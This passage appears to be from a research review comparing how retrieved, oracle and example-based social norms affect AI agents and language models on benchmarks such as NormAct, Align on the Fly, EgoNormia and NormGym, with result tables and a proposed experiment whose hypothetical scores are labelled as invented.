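Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the retrieved norms for relevance and that they tested retrieval with only one planner. The scenes are also synthetic and short, and the norms are not universal.

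### Why a description of the facts helped so much

The people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene was testing. For an agent that has to wash its hands, the description mentions a visible tap and running water but not the tiles or the mirror. Most of the difficulty is in picking out the running water from everything else in the picture, and the planner didn't have to do that. The 67.1% is therefore an upper limit on how well the planner would do if it had to notice the relevant facts itself, just as the score with an oracle norm is an upper limit on how well it would do with retrieved norms.

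One of the eleven descriptions, the one for the friend's ball, also includes an instruction for the agent to consider whether it should enter the bedroom even though the door is open.

The experiment still supports Zhao and colleagues on one point, that the planner knew most of these norms. When water was running, the planner could decide to turn off the tap without being told a rule. In such cases, a norm bank can add little except a reminder.

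The cue in the fourth row of the table came from NormPredictor, a model with 2 billion parameters that receives the picture and the goal, describes the scene and proposes a norm. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 generated images, 100 for each of the eleven task types, paired with texts that state the norm. The test used new scenes but the same eleven norms. The search had to find the right norm among more than 150,000 entries, while NormPredictor mainly had to recognize which of the eleven applied. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that generating norms works better than retrieving them. Searching a bank of only those eleven norms would be a fairer test.

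When Zhao and colleagues withheld the picture from NormPredictor, the agent followed the norm in 36.7% of scenes, down from 50.2%. Joint success fell further, from 46.0% to 15.8%. A cue written from the goal alone seems to have made the agent cautious without specifying how to finish the task.

### When the right norm does not lead to the right action

One of the researchers checked NormPredictor's cues by hand and found that 67.3% named the right norm. In the scenes with the ball in the bedroom, 94% of the cues were right, but the agent found the ball and respected the norm in only 16% of those scenes. Most of its failures there therefore did not come from lacking the norm.

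The effect of stating the specific rule also varied greatly between tasks. These percentages combine the three planners.

| Task | Norm followed, no help | Norm followed, specific rule | Joint success, no help | Joint success, specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to someone | 38.0 | 97.0 | 38.0 | 97.0 |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 | 47.3 |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
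| Waiting in a queue | 9.3 | 32.0 | 9.3 | 32.0 |
| Crossing a road | 37.3 | 38.7 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7 | 92.7 | 56.0 | 42.7 |

Telling the agent to use the crosswalk made almost no difference. The agent moves by naming an object to walk to, so it may not have been able to turn the rule into a route, a problem that better retrieval would not fix.

Supplying the rule against interrupting lowered joint success. In half of the runs with the rule, the agent followed the norm but missed the goal, probably because it avoided interrupting people by asking nobody. A correct norm can therefore make results worse if the system treats it as a reason to give up on the task.

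Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assign a cause to each failure. Together, the three planners failed to recognize the norm in 47.3% of all runs without help and in 12.5% when given the specific rule. However, they failed to balance the norm against the goal more often, with the share rising from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures are approximate, since a researcher who could see the model's labels agreed with only 81% of them.

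### Retrieved and correct rules for questions about law

The 2023 experiments in *Align on the Fly* used models that are now outdated, but they include the most direct comparison of retrieved rules with oracle rules. GPT-4 wrote the 411 multiple-choice questions about Chinese law from rules picked at random from the paper's store, with similar rules added for context. A second run of GPT-4 and three human reviewers removed the bad questions. Every question came from a rule in the store, so missing rules can't explain any of the gap between the results with retrieved rules and those with oracle rules.

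The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column divides the gain from the retrieved rules by the gain from the oracle rules.

| Model | No rules | Retrieved rules | Oracle rules | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.9 | 86.1 | 90.0 | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 76% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 79.1 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 104% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 79.3 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 67% |
| InternLM-Chat-6B | 75.7 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 88% |
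| Llama2-Chat-7B | 60.6 | 63.0 | 64.5 | 63% |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 81.8 | 87.4 | 91.5 | 58% |
| XVERSE-Chat-7B | 79.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 98% |
| DISC-LawLLM-13B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 59% |
| Llama2-Chat-13B | 68.1 | 77.9 | 81.0 | 75% |
| XVERSE-Chat-13B | 77.9 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 80% |
| Qwen-Chat-14B | 85.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 97% |
| InternLM-Chat-20B | 77.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 83% |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 67.6 | 81.0 | 88.6 | 64% |
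| XuanYuan-70B | 84.7 | 94.2 | 95.4 | 89% |

On questions explicitly about law, retrieval delivered about 77% of the possible gain on average, compared with 6% in *NormAct*. The legal questions did not require a system to detect that a rule mattered.

Even with the right (oracle) rule in the prompt, GPT-4 got 9 of the 411 questions wrong and Llama2-Chat-7B got 146 wrong, so these errors did not come from the search. A better search would hardly have helped Llama2-Chat-7B.

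Retrieval helped less on questions that people had written. On 1,706 questions from China's judicial examination, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 8.3 points in the table above. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 62.3%. The researchers suspect that these questions need more complex reasoning.

The test closest to a norm search asked models to label 2,000 situations from NormBank as expected, okay or unexpected. The models were given rules retrieved from a store of 1,000 social rules derived from other NormBank entries. Retrieved rules raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, and no model got above 57% with them. A thousand rules can't cover 2,000 varied situations well, so the right norm was probably often missing. The test never gave models the correct rule for each situation, so that explanation can't be checked.

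### Retrieving solved examples for video questions

*EgoNormia*, the multiple-choice test on first-person video, supports retrieval more strongly. In one of its 1,853 questions, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the model has to choose one of five actions and the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right on 53.7% of the questions, compared with 92.4% for people.

The builders read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and sorted the errors. More than 70% came from faulty reasoning about norms, such as giving priority to the wrong norm, and fewer than 25% came from misperceiving the scene. They concluded that models can describe a scene well enough to search with the description, and that the search could then supply what the models lack.

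Their system therefore supplied five solved questions from similar scenes. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in percent. The last column shows how much the model's list of acceptable actions overlaps with the list people chose.

| Examples supplied | Action and reason | Action | Reason | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 59.6 |
| Random | 41.3 | 51.0 | 45.7 | 52.6 |
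| Five best matches | 49.2 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 56.2 |

For the choice of action alone, random examples produced 6.1 of the 9.6 points gained. The examples may have taught GPT-4o which kind of answer is scored as correct, regardless of the scene. For the choice of reason, random examples did almost nothing, so similarity mattered there.

The builders also tested the method outside its original collection by writing eleven questions about videos from a robot assistant. GPT-4o got both the action and the reason right on one question without examples and on five with examples, while people got eight right. The builders acknowledge that eleven questions are only enough for an illustration.

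Several differences in design could explain why retrieval helped here and hardly helped in *NormAct*. This system retrieved solved questions, which show what to do in a similar scene, while the *NormAct* planner retrieved NormBank entries, which state general expectations that it still had to turn into actions. The query here also described the scene more fully than *NormAct*'s list of objects. Finally, the question asked for the most appropriate action and listed it among the options, which indicated that a norm was at stake. The *NormAct* planner had no such hint, and adding a general reminder to behave well doubled its rate of following norms.

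Whether a system receives a full description or a selection of relevant facts also matters. GPT-4o answered only 21.0% of the *EgoNormia* questions correctly when it received a detailed text description of the scene instead of the video. Another model had written the description without knowing which details would determine the answer. The descriptions in *NormAct* were much shorter, but people had chosen the details, and the planner could still see the picture.

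### Norms that a model can't already know

The norms in *NormAct*, such as queuing, are familiar, so models probably learned them during training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by using 50 invented, arbitrary norms. One forbids moving on any turn whose number is divisible by three, and another requires everyone to leave through the left door.

A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, where the other people are simple programs. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, but isn't told the norm. Whenever someone breaks the norm, a red X marks that person for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer starts new episodes with its best guess at the norm in its prompt. The shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores norms gets 0% joint success.

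When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. Without the norm, Claude Opus 5 had the highest joint success, 55.3%. With the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on norms about where people may go and 84.8% on norms about timing and procedure, which can require keeping track of earlier moves. A route-planning program that knew the norm scored 100%, so the tasks were solvable and the remaining failures came from the model.

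This supports the case for supplying norms, because a 47-point gain is as large as the gain from the specific rule in *NormAct*. But *NormGym* also makes the relevant facts easy to notice, because at every step the newcomer receives a text listing everyone's position, group and last action. The two results are compatible, and each side is right about the kind of case it has tested. *NormAct* tests whether an agent that already knows the norms notices the facts, whereas *NormGym* tests whether an agent that already has the facts can learn a norm.

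Household robots and advice chatbots will meet both norms they already know and norms they have to be told. A robot probably knows that it shouldn't interrupt people, but it can't know in advance that a care home serves snacks by room number. Somebody has to write that rule down for a search to find it, and the robot could then follow it quite reliably.

### What off-target norms do to a model

A search that finds the right norm usually returns others with it. *Align on the Fly* tested the effect of this extra text indirectly, by raising the limit on how much text was retrieved. The system sorts the text by similarity, so later text is usually less relevant. ChatGLM3-6B got 79.3% of the law questions right without rules and 84.2% with a length limit of 1,000, but only 82.5% with a limit of 1,500. XuanYuan-70B reached 94.2% at 1,000 and fell to 93.4% at 2,000. These losses are 7 and 3 questions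 out of 411, so the extra text lowered accuracy only slightly.

Smaller models may be easier to mislead. On the judicial examination, retrieved laws lowered the accuracy of ChatGLM2-6B by 1.8 points and Llama2-Chat-7B by 3.1 points, while the other thirteen models improved. In NORMCRAFT's tests, retrieved norms made a 4-billion-parameter model's answers much worse.

Examples can also lower the scores of larger models. In *EgoNormia*, GPT-4o's score for listing acceptable actions fell from 59.6 to 52.6 with random examples and to 56.2 with the best-matching ones. This may be because the examples emphasize one best action, which could lead the model to reject others that are also acceptable.

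In *NormAct*, Gemini 3 Pro reached its goal slightly more often when given five retrieved norms, and it broke norms about as often as without them. If most of the retrieved norms were irrelevant, the model was good at ignoring them, but it may have ignored the useful ones as well.

Li and colleagues tested a related distraction. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had always succeeded and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody penalized. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, but its joint success fell below 100% for two of the eight.

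False norms seem harder to discard. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the false norm that nobody may move within six squares of a person from another group. It kept this norm for 56 steps while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only when it received a penalty itself. If a model is also this slow to discard a retrieved norm, an error in the bank could affect its behaviour long after it has seen evidence against the norm.

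None of these experiments recorded both how relevant each supplied norm was and what the model did with it. A cleaner test would give the model the oracle norm alone, then with four off-target norms, then with nine, and compare the results.

### Telling a missing norm from a bad search or an ignored norm

When a system does worse with retrieved norms than with the oracle norm, the bank may lack the norm, the query may fail to find it, or the other retrieved norms may distract the model. A system can also fail with the oracle norm because it ignores or misapplies it.

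In *Align on the Fly*, the store contained the rule for every law question, so the 3.2 points GPT-4 lost by using retrieved rules instead of oracle rules must come from the search or from distraction. The 2.2% of questions it got wrong with the oracle rule reflect misapplied rules or bad questions. *NormGym* involves no search, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.3% failure rate with the true norm measures only how well it applies a norm. *NormAct* measures the combined effect of finding and applying norms but can't separate the two.

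*NormAct* would be well suited to separating the causes because its 550 scenes involve only eleven norms. Researchers could add these norms to NormBank and run the planner under three new conditions between the two existing ones. All five conditions should present norms in the same form, either as hints or as part of the task. The middle three scores below are invented.

| Condition | Norm followed | What the increase over the previous row measures |
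|---|---|---|
| Search NormBank as it is | 24.5% (measured) | |
| Add the eleven norms to the bank | 30% | norms missing from the bank |
| Also put the relevant facts in the query | 55% | a query that leaves out the relevant facts |
| Put the right norm in the list of five by hand | 66% | norms that the search still fails to find |
| Supply the right norm alone | 70.4% (measured) | distraction by the other norms |

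The remaining 29.6% would be scenes in which the planner had the right norm and still didn't follow it. With these invented scores, the query would be the largest problem a search engineer could fix, and adding norms to the bank would help little. If the third row stayed near 30% and the fourth rose to 66%, the problem would be the encoder or the reranker.

The effect of adding norms to the bank or improving the query depends on which is done first, because a norm can help only if it is in the bank and the query finds it. Researchers should therefore also test the better query on the original bank. In both tests, the planner must not see the added facts directly, since those facts alone raised its score to 67.1%.

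This experiment would take four new conditions, including the better query on the original bank, or 2,200 runs per planner. Checking the norms that the original search returned would take another 2,750 relevance judgments, five for each scene. The same runs could also be used to measure how often the planner followed a retrieved norm that applied, which nobody has yet measured for a norm bank.
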